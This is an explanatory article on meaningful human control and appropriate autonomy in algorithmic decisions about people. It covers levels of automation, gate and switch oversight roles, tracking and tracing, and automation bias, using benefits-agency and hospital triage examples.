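# Meaningful Human Control and Appropriate Autonomy in Algorithmic Decisions About People

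## What part can a person play in an automated decision?

Meaningful human control is enough control over a computer system that its decisions respond to human reasons and some person can fairly bear responsibility for them (philosophers call these conditions tracking and tracing). People call for it wherever organisations use software to make decisions about identifiable individuals, such as when banks score loan applicants, hospitals flag patients for follow-up, employers screen job applications and armed forces select targets. An algorithmic decision here means any decision about a person that a computer system's output makes or materially shapes. Appropriate autonomy is the degree of independent decision-making that a system's reliability, the stakes and the available oversight justify for a given task.

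Most algorithmic decisions involve both a person and a machine, although public debate tends to ask which of the two decides. The person's part can be large, small or only a formality.

### One decision in four steps

A hypothetical benefits agency suspends payments when it suspects fraud. It gathers data about a claimant, uses the data to calculate a suspicion score, chooses a response and carries it out. The agency can automate any of these steps, meaning that a device independently carries out a function that a human used to carry out. This definition comes from *Automation* (2003), part of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard.

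Each step can also be automated to different degrees. A caseworker may phone employers, or a program may compare every claim with tax records overnight and leave the caseworker to follow up on the gaps. The score may come from the caseworker's experience, a paper points sheet, or a statistical model whose result the caseworker can adjust. The software may then list possible responses, recommend one, or choose one itself. Finally, a clerk may enter the suspension, or the payment system may block the transfer automatically.

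Two agencies that call themselves half automated could have little in common. In one, software gathers data and scores claimants, and an official decides. In the other, caseworkers investigate by hand and enter a finding, then software sets the penalty and stops the payments. The official in the first agency makes the final decision, but she sees only the claimants the software has selected.

### From lists to levels

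Research on dividing work between people and machines goes back to a 1951 report on air navigation and traffic control, which the psychologist Paul Fitts edited for the US National Research Council. Engineers remember it for listing what people do better and what machines do better, an approach they nicknamed MABA-MABA ("men are better at, machines are better at"). *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a study of how law places people in automated processes, gives a present-day version in which people are better at judging context, while algorithms can weigh more factors and treat like cases alike.

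Such lists leave out how handing over a task changes the job that remains. A caseworker who used to investigate now watches a screen, and people are bad at watching for long periods. In 1983, the National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* described a growing class of jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

Engineers responded by defining levels between fully human and fully automatic control. Sheridan and Verplank set out ten levels of automation in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles. In the version that later became standard, the person does everything unaided at level 1. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers all the options, then a few, then one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it allows a limited time for a veto before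 acting. From level 7 it acts without offering a veto. At level 7 it always informs the person afterwards, at level 8 only on request, and at level 9 only if its program determines that it should. At level 10 it ignores the person altogether. According to *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), the middle levels were attractive partly because they might keep operators involved enough to know what was going on.

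The benefits agency might be at level 10 for gathering data and level 4 for choosing a response, so a single number still cannot describe it. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) separated four functions, each with its own range of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing the action. The four steps of the benefits case correspond to these functions.

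### Control and automation as two dimensions

Even with four functions, the levels rest on the assumption that more automation means less human control. Shneiderman (2020) rejects this assumption in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* and admits that he repeated it in his own textbook. He puts automation and human control on separate axes, so a design can be high on both. A camera can set the focus and exposure while the photographer decides what to photograph and when. A highly automated surgical robot lets the surgeon cut more precisely than they could by hand.

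Shneiderman also sees uses for the other corners of his diagram. Airbags and pacemakers combine high automation with low human control because nobody has time to intervene. He accepts this if their makers design and test them with great care and monitor them in use. Piano playing and cycling combine high control with low automation, and people do them for the effort. Clocks and mousetraps are low on both. He also warns against excessive automation and excessive human control. The makers of the Boeing 737 MAX left an automatic flight-control function out of the manual and did not train pilots to override it. Human control can also be deadly when drivers take curves too fast, so some railways have systems that prevent it.

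The two axes distinguish arrangements at the benefits agency that the ten levels conflate. Automation and control would both be high if software gathered the records, computed the score and drafted the letter, while the official could see which record raised the score, correct it, and halt the whole batch if something looked wrong. A clerk who cannot depart from a paper checklist has neither automation nor control.

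The examples show that more automation does not have to mean less human control, but they do not show that every task can be designed to have both. Shneiderman himself places designs that achieve both for complex tasks at the research frontier. Decisions about other people raise a further difficulty. A photographer operates the camera and also gets the picture, whereas in a benefits agency the official operates the system and the claimant lives with the result. A design could combine high automation with high control for the official and still leave the claimant with no influence.

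Designers still build on this approach but dispute parts of it. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, accepts that AI systems can be collaborators as long as people lead and keep ultimate authority. Shneiderman denies that computers are teammates or collaborators.

### Gates and switches

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) classifies a person's role by what would happen without them, which cannot be determined from their degree of control alone. A person is in the loop, acting as a gate, if the process cannot yield a decision without their contribution. A person is on the loop, acting as a switch, if the process yields decisions by default but the person can prevent, change or override them, or alter the process itself. On the ten-level scale, the boundary between these roles falls between level 5, where the computer waits for approval, and level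 6, where it waits only for an objection. The scale treats this step as one more increment, although it changes the kind of causal role the person has.

One way to apply the test is to suppose the official goes home ill. If every suspension needs her signature, cases pile up and claimants keep receiving their money. If she only has two days to veto each suspension, they all go through, including the mistaken ones. A gate is not always better for the people affected, though. If the software were approving new claims and each approval needed her signature, applicants would get nothing while she was away.

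Switches differ in when they work. Synchronous oversight allows a person to intervene before the particular decision takes effect. Under asynchronous oversight a person reviews past decisions and corrects how the system will behave in future. Anticipatory oversight consists in setting, and later revising, the limits within which the system may decide. The benefits case in four versions looks like this:

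| Arrangement | If the official does nothing | What she can do for this claimant | Her position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-off required | Payment continues | Withhold approval | In the loop |
| Two-day veto window | Payment stops after two days | Veto the suspension in time | On the loop, synchronous |
| Weekly audit | Payment stops at once | Nothing before the money stops; she can change the scoring for later cases | On the loop, asynchronous |
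| Limits set in advance | Payment stops at once if the case falls within the limits | Nothing at the time; she may have ruled out such suspensions beforehand | On the loop, anticipatory |

Oversight counts as synchronous here if the person can act before the decision takes effect, however long the delay. Suppose the agency holds each week's suspensions until Friday, has an official review them, and then puts into effect those she has not objected to. Baum and Laux would call this synchronous oversight with some latency, even though it happens weekly like the audit.

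Every programmer sets limits of some kind, so limits set in advance count as anticipatory oversight only if they apply to a system in service, suit the particular setting in which it is deployed, and can be revised in light of what it does. An official might forbid automatic suspension of any household with a disabled child, cap the number of suspensions per day, and tighten both rules after seeing a quarter's results. Rules that nobody can revise during the system's life are part of its design. Baum and Laux give the example of a car's emergency brake, which acts too quickly for any driver to correct but whose sensitivity a driver may be able to adjust beforehand. They expect this form of control to remain workable for AI agents that act too fast for live review, though they have so far only sketched that case.

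A person's place in the causal chain does not show how well they do their job. An official may click "approve" four hundred times a day without reading, yet no case can proceed without that click. Another who reads every file during the veto window and rightly lets a suspension stand has not affected the outcome, though she would have stopped a wrongful suspension. For this reason, Baum and Laux reserve the term "human oversight" for people on the loop who are systematically prepared to monitor the process and able to intervene to reduce its risks substantially. Someone who must approve each case is, in that role, part of the process. She may also oversee it, but she would be judging a process she helps to run, so they suggest adding an independent overseer elsewhere in the organisation. They treat her place in the chain as separate from whether she forms her own view alongside the machine's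 output (complementary intelligence) or understands the case through the machine's representation of it (hybrid intelligence).

Usage outside this scheme is inconsistent. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) adds "human out of the loop", for systems that run without direct human input or intervention, and "human in command", for a person who determines at a high level how a system functions. Crootof and colleagues count anyone who can intervene in an individual decision as in the loop, including many people whom others would describe as on the loop. In *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows*, Cheng and Cheng (2026) use "human in the loop" for systems in which AI drives the decisions and people step in selectively, and "AI in the loop" for those in which the person remains the main decision-maker.

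Each of these labels also depends on which tasks one counts as part of the process. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a lift, which no longer has a human operator if its task is to move up and down on request, but is operated by the passenger if the task includes choosing the floor. Similarly, an official may be in the loop for choosing suspensions but out of it for scoring. Even when she is involved in neither, other people selected the data, set the threshold and bought the software, so "out of the loop" can only mean out of the individual decision.

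### What the person is there for

A gate or a switch is a position, and organisations fill it for very different reasons. Crootof and colleagues distinguish nine, and one person often serves several at once:

- Correction: catching plain errors, adjusting a sound general result to unusual circumstances, or countering a bias in the system.
- Resilience: taking over, or shutting the system down, when it fails.
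- Justification: giving the claimant reasons that she can accept or contest.
- Dignity: making sure that someone treats her as a person and not as a data record.
- Accountability: being the one who answers for the outcome, fairly or otherwise.
- Standing in: showing that the authorities have done something about the risks of automation, whether or not it works.
- Friction: slowing the process down.
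- Keeping a job, which the three lawyers call the "warm body" role.
- Interface: entering data for the claimant, or translating the system's output for her.

Michigan's unemployment agency provides a real case similar to the invented one. Its system, MIDAS, flagged claimants for fraud and sent questionnaires to mailboxes they often didn't check. When a claimant didn't reply, it began taking money from their tax refunds and wages without human involvement. Crootof and colleagues, relying on a 2017 Associated Press report, say a later audit found that 93 per cent of these fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44 per cent where a person had reviewed the case. The reviewed cases may have differed from the rest, so the gap is only rough evidence of how much the reviewers helped. After a class action, the state promised to involve a person in every fraud determination. The audit's figures suggest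 that this would help, but reviewers who still get 44 per cent of fraud findings wrong are poor at correcting errors. They could still be entirely adequate for slowing decisions down or for putting a person's name on the file.

A person may be able to play one of these roles but not the others, because each has different requirements. To correct errors, she must have the power to change the result. To justify a decision honestly, she needs insight into how the system reached it, but not the power to alter it. To absorb the blame she needs neither, and merely being there may be enough. Imagine an official who must sign each suspension but sees only the score and has two minutes per case. She slows the process, and the agency can point to her when a claimant sues, but she cannot explain the score or detect that it rests on another person's wages. Giving her the full file and the authority to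 reverse the decision would remove those obstacles, but not automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when other available evidence shows it to be wrong. An adviser on the agency's helpline, by contrast, might be able to explain exactly why the money stopped but have no power to restart it.

Crootof and colleagues therefore argue that when lawmakers require a human in a decision, they should state that person's purpose. They expect some resistance, because few organisations will admit to employing someone to take the blame, and professionals who want to keep their jobs have good reason to say they are there to correct errors. Sometimes they do correct them. But if errors are the main concern, a more accurate system may be the better remedy, and it would also spare the claimant the reviewer's mistakes.

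## What makes human control meaningful?

### Why a finger on the button was not enough

A 2011 UK Ministry of Defence doctrine note on unmanned aircraft described a drone that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor, who decides whether to attack. The note added that letting the aircraft fire based on its own sensors would be a small technical step, and would be legal if the controlling system properly assessed the principles of the law of war. In March 2013 a minister nevertheless promised Parliament that weapons would "always be under human control".

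*Killer Robots* (2013), a commentary by Article 36, a British organisation that works on the control of weapons, showed that a promise of human control can mean little. Somebody always sets some parameters of a weapon's mission, so even a fully autonomous weapon is under human control in a sense. Article 36 asked for meaningful human control over each individual attack. The people who plan and launch an attack would need to know the target area, why a particular object had been suggested as a target, the mission's purpose and what the weapon would do in that area. An operator would have to take a positive action to start the attack, and the people who judged the information and carried out the attack would be accountable for the outcome.

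In a later paper for treaty talks on weapons, Article 36 (2016) based the demand for meaningful human control on two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding what is going on, does not control the attack in any substantive sense. "Meaningful" control therefore requires more than pressing the button, and Article 36 left others to negotiate exactly how much more.

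In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) try to locate the threshold for meaningful control, beginning with the ways a person can be present but not in control. An operator may influence part of a process but not the part that matters most morally. She may lack information or options. Even with both, she may be unable to react appropriately or may misunderstand what the machine can do. Simply naming someone as responsible can also fail in law, because criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, so a court may refuse to convict a person who was merely present.

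### Guidance control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven took their theory from an older debate about when people control their own actions. Some philosophers believe people are responsible only if their decisions are free from the ordinary causes of behaviour, such as genes, upbringing and brain chemistry. Compatibilists think people can be responsible even though their actions have such causes, as long as they control those actions in the right way. Compatibilism suits the problem of automation because it doesn't require a special human power at the moment of choice, so it leaves open whether someone can hand part of a decision to a machine and remain responsible for it.

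The compatibilist theory they chose comes from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's 1998 book on responsibility and control. Fischer and Ravizza call the control that responsibility requires "guidance control". Whether a person has it depends on the process that actually produced the action, such as ordinary deliberation or a phobia, which Fischer and Ravizza call the mechanism.

The mechanism must first be moderately responsive to reasons. In a sufficiently broad range of circumstances, it must enable the person to recognise a strong reason to act differently and to act on it. An agoraphobic may see someone in the street whom he could rescue without serious risk, and know that he ought to help, but his phobia keeps him indoors and would do so however good the reason for leaving. A person who stays indoors because she is busy, but would run out if she heard a scream, has a responsive mechanism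 even on a day when nobody screams. She needs only this disposition and doesn't have to be able to bring about the circumstances that would trigger it.

The mechanism must also be the agent's own, which for Fischer and Ravizza means that she has taken responsibility for it. This requires her to see that her decisions affect the world and that other people may react to her morally because of those effects, and to hold both beliefs on appropriate evidence. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has taken responsibility for a random mechanism and can't use the coin toss as an excuse. A brainwashed person may weigh reasons quite flexibly, but she does so through a mechanism that isn't her own.

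### Tracking and tracing

Fischer and Ravizza wrote about a single human mind. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the mechanism to include the devices, interfaces and other people through which someone acts. For example, a commander, a weapon and the staff who maintain the weapon form one mechanism, and the two requirements apply to the whole.

Responsiveness to reasons is here called "tracking," a term from the philosopher Robert Nozick. He held that a belief counts as knowledge only if the person would hold it if it were true and would not hold it if it were false. A thermometer tracks temperature in this way. A classifier that tells photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies may not track the animal at all. In one well-known case, the system got its answers right by looking for snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky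 in the snow as a wolf.

A decision system needs two such links. It must follow the relevant facts, and its behaviour must change with the moral reasons people have in light of those facts. The philosophers require it to be "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", and somebody must be able to demonstrate and verify this. These requirements apply however many layers of software and equipment lie between a person and the final effect.

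Ownership becomes tracing. Moral philosophers already use this idea for the drunk driver, who can't control the car at the moment of the crash but is responsible because he chose to drink knowing that he would drive. With a complex system the trail may lead to someone other than the last person to touch it. The tracing condition requires at least one person, among those who design, program, operate or deploy the system, who meets two requirements together:

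- This person understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have.
- The same person understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects, given their role.

The two kinds of understanding are often split between different people. Programmers may know a weapon's limits very well but assume that the commander is responsible for its use, while the commander accepts that responsibility but overestimates the weapon. Nobody then meets the condition, which results in a responsibility gap, a harm for which it seems someone should be held responsible although no one meets the conditions for it.

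Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that both conditions are necessary because a system that lacks either one resembles a person we would excuse. A system without tracking is like someone acting under a drug or a phobia, because humans cause what it does but their reasons don't guide it. A system without tracing is like someone who is being manipulated and responds to reasons that are not their own. A system that meets both conditions may still do wrong. In their example, a commander carries out an unlawful attack with a weapon that she knows cannot comply with the law of war. They count this as meaningful control because the weapon serves her reasons and she is plainly culpable.

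Neither condition refers to the timing of the decision. The philosopher Peter Asaro and others hold that a human operator must decide to initiate each attack shortly before it happens, much as Article 36 had demanded in 2013. Mark Roorda replied that commanders keep enough control if they follow NATO's targeting procedures before they deploy the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that people can exercise control at a distance in space and time. They also argue that people can achieve it by changing the surroundings. For example, a car that cannot deal safely with cyclists may still be under meaningful control in a lane that cyclists cannot enter.

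They don't accept that procedures are enough, though. A general who deploys an autonomous weapon has to judge how accurate it is, whether it can comply with the law in that particular place, how well it resists tampering, how well its operators are trained and whether anyone could switch it off in time. A rule requiring the general to know all this doesn't ensure that the general does. People who rely on computers may also feel less responsible for the results, and a commander who doesn't regard the weapon's actions as her own fails the condition regardless of the regulations. Anticipatory oversight can therefore be meaningful control, but only if the person who sets the limits understands what the system will do within them.

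### A triage score

Suppose a hospital's emergency department uses software to score each arriving patient from 1 (can wait) to 10 (needs a doctor now), based on symptoms, pulse, blood pressure and medical record. Doctors see the patients with the highest scores first. The purpose is to prioritize the patients whom waiting would harm most. The senior doctor who runs the department chose the software and approved its use.

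In the model's training data, seriously ill patients tended to have long medical records, so the model gives the length of the record a lot of weight. This works well for the hospital's regular patients. Then a woman who moved to the city last month comes in with early signs of sepsis. The hospital has no record of her, so she scores 3. She would have scored 8 with the same symptoms and a long record. Because of her low score, a man with a sprained wrist and a long history of heart trouble goes ahead of her.

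Tracking fails here because the score depends on the file, just as the classifier's output depended on the snow. Tracing holds because the senior doctor knew she would have to answer for the queue and was in a position to understand the system. The supplier's test report, which showed the problem, was on her desk, even if she never read the relevant page.

Now suppose the supplier has repaired the model so that it ranks newcomers and regulars alike by how ill they are. If a blood pressure reading is missing, however, the software still fills in a normal value. The supplier's engineers know this, but they consider how the score is used to be the hospital's responsibility. At this hospital, a nurse measures everyone's blood pressure at the door, so no reading is missing and the score reflects urgency as it should. The senior doctor knows she is responsible for the queue, but the manual doesn't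 mention the filled-in value and she has no way to discover it.

This time tracking holds, partly because of the nurse at the door. Tracing fails because the engineers who understand the system don't regard themselves as answerable for it, and the doctor who is answerable can't understand it. This failure does no harm until a manager who is short of nurses drops the measurement. Patients in shock then get normal values and low scores, and nobody who knew the danger thought it was their job to object. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven intend tracing to prevent such cases as well as to find the responsible person afterwards.

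The example also shows that the phrase "in a position to understand" is vague. The engineers may not have felt answerable, but they could still have been in a position to understand that others would blame them. On a generous reading, almost any competent engineer would meet the condition. The philosophers' own case of the programmers and the commander suggests a stricter reading, on which a person must actually see the responsibility as theirs.

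In both versions, a nurse could have been sitting at the screen with the power to reorder the queue. She would be on the loop, but that alone would not determine whether either condition was met.

### Near and distant reasons

People usually have several reasons for one action. Giulio Mecacci and Filippo Santoni de Sio (2020, discussed in Veluwenkamp, 2022) ordered these reasons by how close they are to what the system does. For example, a car steers right because the driver intends to leave the motorway. She is leaving the motorway to go home, and she wants to be home early so that she can sleep and do well at work the next day. Closer reasons tend to be simpler and nearer in time to the action. More distant reasons explain why a system follows one strategy rather than another. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) places society's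 values and norms at the far end of the scale.

The scale makes it easier to see how a system can obey everyone and still be out of control. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a system can follow near reasons perfectly while failing on distant ones. The first triage score is an example. The software gives the nurse the next patient when she asks, and when she moves somebody up the list, they stay there. But over a year, the department fails newcomers, whom it is meant to treat like everyone else.

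It also widens the group of people who may have some control. A legislator who forbids hospitals to rank patients by insurance status can shape every hospital queue in the country without ever using the ranking system. Calvert criticises one framework for autonomous weapons because it concentrates on the operator and leaves such people out. He and his colleagues have built a model for automated driving that estimates how much meaningful control each person involved could exercise.

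### Four properties to design for

Engineers can't build "responsiveness to relevant moral reasons" directly, so Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) proposed four more practical properties in *Meaningful human control*. The right-hand column applies them to the triage score.

| Property | In the emergency department |
|---|---|
| People have explicitly defined the morally significant situations in which the system ought to operate | The hospital states which patients the score may rank, and sends the others, perhaps infants, straight to a nurse |
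| People and machine have appropriate and mutually compatible representations | The nurse and the software mean the same thing by "urgent", and she can see when a reading is missing |
| A person's responsibility matches their ability and authority to control the system | The senior doctor answers for the queue only if she can have the score tested, changed or switched off |
| Explicit links connect the machine's actions to people who are aware of their moral responsibility | The hospital can connect each ranking with the people who approved the model and its settings, and they know it |

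The first two properties help mainly with tracking and the other two with tracing, but the division isn't strict. For example, when the nurse can see that a reading is missing, the senior doctor also learns something about the system she is responsible for.

The third property is probably the easiest to check and the one that organisations have most reason to avoid. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) applies it to AI systems that write software, arguing that an organisation that leaves responsibility with one role while operational control lies elsewhere has built the gap into its design. It is a sound principle of fairness, but the same work acknowledges that strong evidence for the practice is still lacking, and nobody has yet shown how much harm it prevents.

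### Whose reasons count?

The supplier of the triage score wants high average accuracy. The hospital's manager wants to meet a waiting-time target, which is easier if patients with minor injuries go first. The nurse wants a doctor to see a child whose appearance worries her, and a man with a kidney stone wants pain relief. The score can't reflect all of these reasons at once.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deliberately leave open whose reasons a system must follow. Their definition requires only that the reasons be human and relevant, so a system may be under meaningful control while ignoring its operator, if it sufficiently follows the reasons of designers, legislators or others. They accept that two people could agree on the definition and still disagree about whether a system meets it, because they disagree about which norms the system should serve. For cars, they suggest that the vehicle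 should obey traffic rules as the public authority has set them, not one driver's peculiar reading of them.

That answer works because a legitimate authority has already decided. Few hospitals have rules for ranking patients that are as settled as the highway code, and the near-to-distant scale doesn't supply them. If the more distant reason always took priority, the hospital's policy would override the nurse's judgement, which is right if the policy is "sickest first" but wrong if it is the waiting-time target.

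The definition has a larger omission for decisions about people, because it doesn't require anybody to ask for the reasons of the people affected. When the philosophers list whose reasons a system might follow, they name people who make, use or regulate it. The definition doesn't exclude the reasons of those affected, and the philosophers do expect a healthcare robot to respond to signs of distress in the person it serves. But a benefits agency's fraud score could follow the agency's and the legislature's reasons, and so meet the condition, while the claimants had no say. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* uses a different condition, which is whether the system follows the justified reasons or expectations of the people it affects. That would make the claimant's view part of the test.

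Veluwenkamp, a philosopher also at Delft, narrows the disagreement in another way, by distinguishing motivating reasons from normative ones. A motivating reason is the state of mind that moves someone to act, while a normative reason is a fact that actually counts in favour of the action. Someone who carries an umbrella because she wrongly expects rain has a motivating reason but no normative one. Several writers on meaningful control had interpreted "reasons" as intentions and plans, which are close to motivating reasons. Veluwenkamp argues that this can't be right if the theory is to rest on guidance control. A drug addict acts on motivating reasons, since she wants the drug and believes it will give her a high, but she lacks control because she cannot respond to the good reasons for stopping.

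If the nurse believes that the woman with sepsis is merely anxious, a score that copied the nurse's opinion would reflect her motivating reason but miss the normative one, which is the infection. So the people in charge can't make something relevant just by wanting it to be. Somebody still has to find out what the good reasons are. The parties will disagree about that too, but their disagreement will at least be about the patients rather than about who is in charge.

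### Can a statistical model respond to a reason?

A triage model calculates one number from others without understanding that a patient might die, whereas Fischer and Ravizza's condition requires recognising reasons. One could therefore argue that software only ever correlates with reasons, and that calling this "tracking" is misleading.

Article 36 similarly argues that machines do not apply legal rules. A weapon that fires at certain heat patterns is carrying out a process, and a human commander has to anticipate the results. This is consistent with the Delft account, which doesn't require the machine to understand anything, but does require the behaviour of the whole system of people and machines to vary with people's reasons.

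Tracking differs from mere correlation in how the system would behave if circumstances were different. A high accuracy rate for last year's patients shows only a correlation. To show tracking, the hospital would have to enter the same symptoms with and without a medical record, then the same record with different symptoms, and see which changes affect the score. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explicitly say that a probabilistic system may meet the tracking condition, provided someone sets a reasonable threshold for how reliable it must be for its purpose.

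This reply seems right, but it makes the condition hard to verify, because circumstances can differ in endless ways and a hospital can test only some of them. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), which adapts both conditions to research done with machine learning, treats the condition as unmet when nobody can establish the link. By that standard, many systems that work well would fail for lack of testing.

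Some reasons also never reach the model. A woman with a broken wrist whispers to the nurse that the man beside her broke it. That is a strong reason to move her to another room immediately, but the software has no field for it, so a more accurate model would not help. The department can still respond if the nurse is free to move the patient. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a study of people working with swarms of robots, accordingly treats meaningful human control as a property of the whole system of people and technology, from design and training through deployment to review.

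### Control, or only responsibility?

For Veluwenkamp, a person has meaningful control over a system when they have the kind of control that makes them morally responsible for what it does. The concept must therefore let us establish that someone is responsible and identify who it is. Suppose a weapon always selects the option with the fewest casualties. That may be an admirable rule, but if the weapon kills someone unjustly, we can't tell from the rule whom to hold responsible.

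Some advocates of the Delft account use tracking to identify this person. They argue that the people whose reasons the system follows are the ones who control it and answer for it. Veluwenkamp objects that this depends on a disputed view of morality. Some reasons are tied to a particular person, such as my reason to visit a woman because she is my mother. Others are the same for everyone, such as the reason to do whatever produces the most happiness. According to classical utilitarianism, all moral reasons are shared. If that is true, the nurse, the supplier and the manager all have the same moral reasons for how to rank patients. The score can follow those reasons perfectly without showing which of the three controls it and answers for it.

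He sees three ways to resolve the problem. Supporters of the account could deny that all reasons are shared, but this would commit a design standard to one side of a long dispute in ethics. They could return to motivating reasons, which always belong to someone, but guidance control would then no longer support their account. He prefers the third option, which is to stop using tracking to assign responsibility and use tracing instead.

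His preferred option is sensible, but combined with his point about normative reasons, it changes the conclusion about the commander and her unlawful attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that the weapon meets the tracking condition because it responds to her reasons. If tracking concerns good reasons, the weapon fails the condition, since the strongest reasons are against the attack. She is still responsible, because the attack traces to her. An arrangement could therefore lack meaningful control without leaving a responsibility gap. Tracking would concern whether decisions respond to good reasons, and tracing would concern who is responsible for them, so an organisation could not cite meeting one condition as evidence that it meets the other.

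Neither condition covers whether people get the results they want, which is much of what people ordinarily mean by control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) starts with results and defines control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. Control in this sense requires the ability to set and revise goals, a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and enough capacity to deal with obstacles. The goals of the parts must also fit the goals of the whole.

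If a hospital has a well-tested score and an accountable senior doctor but far too few doctors on duty, it can rank every patient correctly while patients wait nine hours and some die. The ranking may meet both Delft conditions. By Chin and colleagues' definition, though, the hospital has lost control of its goal because it lacks capacity, even though the software has gained no control of its own. They stress that people can lose control in this way through AI far below superhuman ability.

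Their definition has the opposite weakness, because it does not require the goals to be good or anyone to answer for them. Under it, a hospital that reliably used the score to favour profitable patients would be fully in control. The definition does make clear that control always belongs to someone, at some level. For example, the nurse may lose control of the order of the queue while the hospital keeps control of safety, and the patient may have no control even when the hospital does.

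### Is the term too elastic?

Many critics think the phrase is too broad to guide anyone. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research noticed early that people had dropped the words "over individual attacks". Its *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* asks whether they now meant control over weapon systems, their critical functions or each attack. The same ambiguity affects the hospital, which might control the choice of software, the ranking rule or each patient's place in the queue. Calvert reports that Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre criticised the continued use of the concept without consensus or a clear way to apply it. He adds that the interpretations have since diverged further.

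Some definitions of meaningful human control contradict each other. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, acknowledge that the term has no universally accepted definition and describe it as combining human understanding, intervention and traceable responsibility. They require that people be able to take part at the critical stages and that, in high-risk uses, the machine only advise while a person makes the final decision. A triage score that ranked patients automatically, within limits that the senior doctor had set and understood, could meet the Delft conditions but not Liu and Xu's. If a regulator demanded "meaningful human control" without defining it, the hospital would not know which conditions to meet.

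Article 36 replies that "meaningful" is deliberately vague and was meant to start a negotiation over the elements of control. It argues that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would be just as empty until someone spelled out those elements. Researchers have since tried to make the idea measurable. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, interviewers have used tracking and tracing to question 103 users of Tesla's driver-assistance features. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) combines measurements of how people drive partially automated cars with questionnaires about how much control they felt they had. Both kinds of evidence are useful, because a driver may feel in control of a car that she could not stop in time. But the patient in the queue has no direct contact with the score, unlike a driver, who can feel the car move.

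The defence works for diplomats, who needed a phrase on which they could begin to agree, but it is less useful to a hospital buying software. If the contract says only that the score will remain "under meaningful human control", the hospital cannot check whether the supplier has delivered. To make that possible, the hospital could specify which decisions the clause covers, which reasons the score must follow, which of them takes priority in a conflict, how many urgent patients the score may miss, and who will both understand it and answer for it.

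## Do human reviewers catch a system's mistakes?

Suppose the benefits agency's software decides to suspend payments to 1,000 claimants, and 50 of these decisions are wrong. A reviewer checks all 1,000 and corrects 20 of the 50 errors, but she also overturns 60 suspensions that were right. Her review raises the number of wrong decisions from 50 to 90, although the agency can truthfully say that she saved 20 people from losing their payments by mistake.

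If all errors count equally, review helps only when the reviewer corrects more mistakes than she introduces. This gets harder as the software improves, because she has fewer errors to find and more correct decisions that she could wrongly overturn. She caught 20 of the 50 errors, or 40 per cent, so wrongly overturning 20 of the 950 correct suspensions, about 2 per cent, would have cancelled out the benefit. If the software had made only 10 errors, she would have caught 4 at the same rate, and 4 wrongful reversals among the 990 correct suspensions would have cancelled out the benefit.

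However, the two kinds of mistake may not do equal harm. A family can lose its home because of a wrongful suspension, while a wrongful reversal costs the agency some money. Twenty corrections outweigh 60 new errors if a wrongful suspension is more than three times as bad as a wrongful reversal, and many people would say it is. The agency can make this comparison only if it counts both kinds of mistake.

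Most experiments with doctors have found that they accept a system's wrong outputs, while most field studies of judges have found that they depart from its recommendations, sometimes with better results and sometimes with worse.

### Accepting a wrong output

Psychologists first described automation bias in aviation. Skitka and colleagues (1999) had people fly simulated missions, some with an automated aid that was usually but not always right. People with the aid missed events that it failed to flag (errors of omission) and followed its advice when reliable instruments contradicted it (errors of commission). *Black Box Warning*, an article on AI in infectious disease medicine, quotes their conclusion that automated cues make people less likely to "put forth the cognitive effort to seek out other diagnostic information". At the benefits agency, a caseworker would commit an error of omission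 by never opening a claim that the software had not flagged, and an error of commission by signing a suspension even though the file shows that an employer reported the same wages twice.

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) measured how often radiologists follow bad advice. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the least experienced rated 19.8 per cent correctly, the moderately experienced 24.8 per cent and the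 very experienced 45.5 per cent.

The radiologists did no unaided readings, so these figures don't show how many of the 12 they would have got right by themselves. The researchers also chose the 30 per cent error rate, so it doesn't measure how often any product on the market is wrong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes another study, a simulation with 223 health professionals, in which wrong AI advice pushed accuracy significantly below the unaided level. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites earlier work in which incorrect computer prompts led readers to miss cancers they had read correctly without them. It also cites an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Doctors did worse with inaccurate advice whatever the label,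 so part of what looks like deference to machines may be deference to advice in general.

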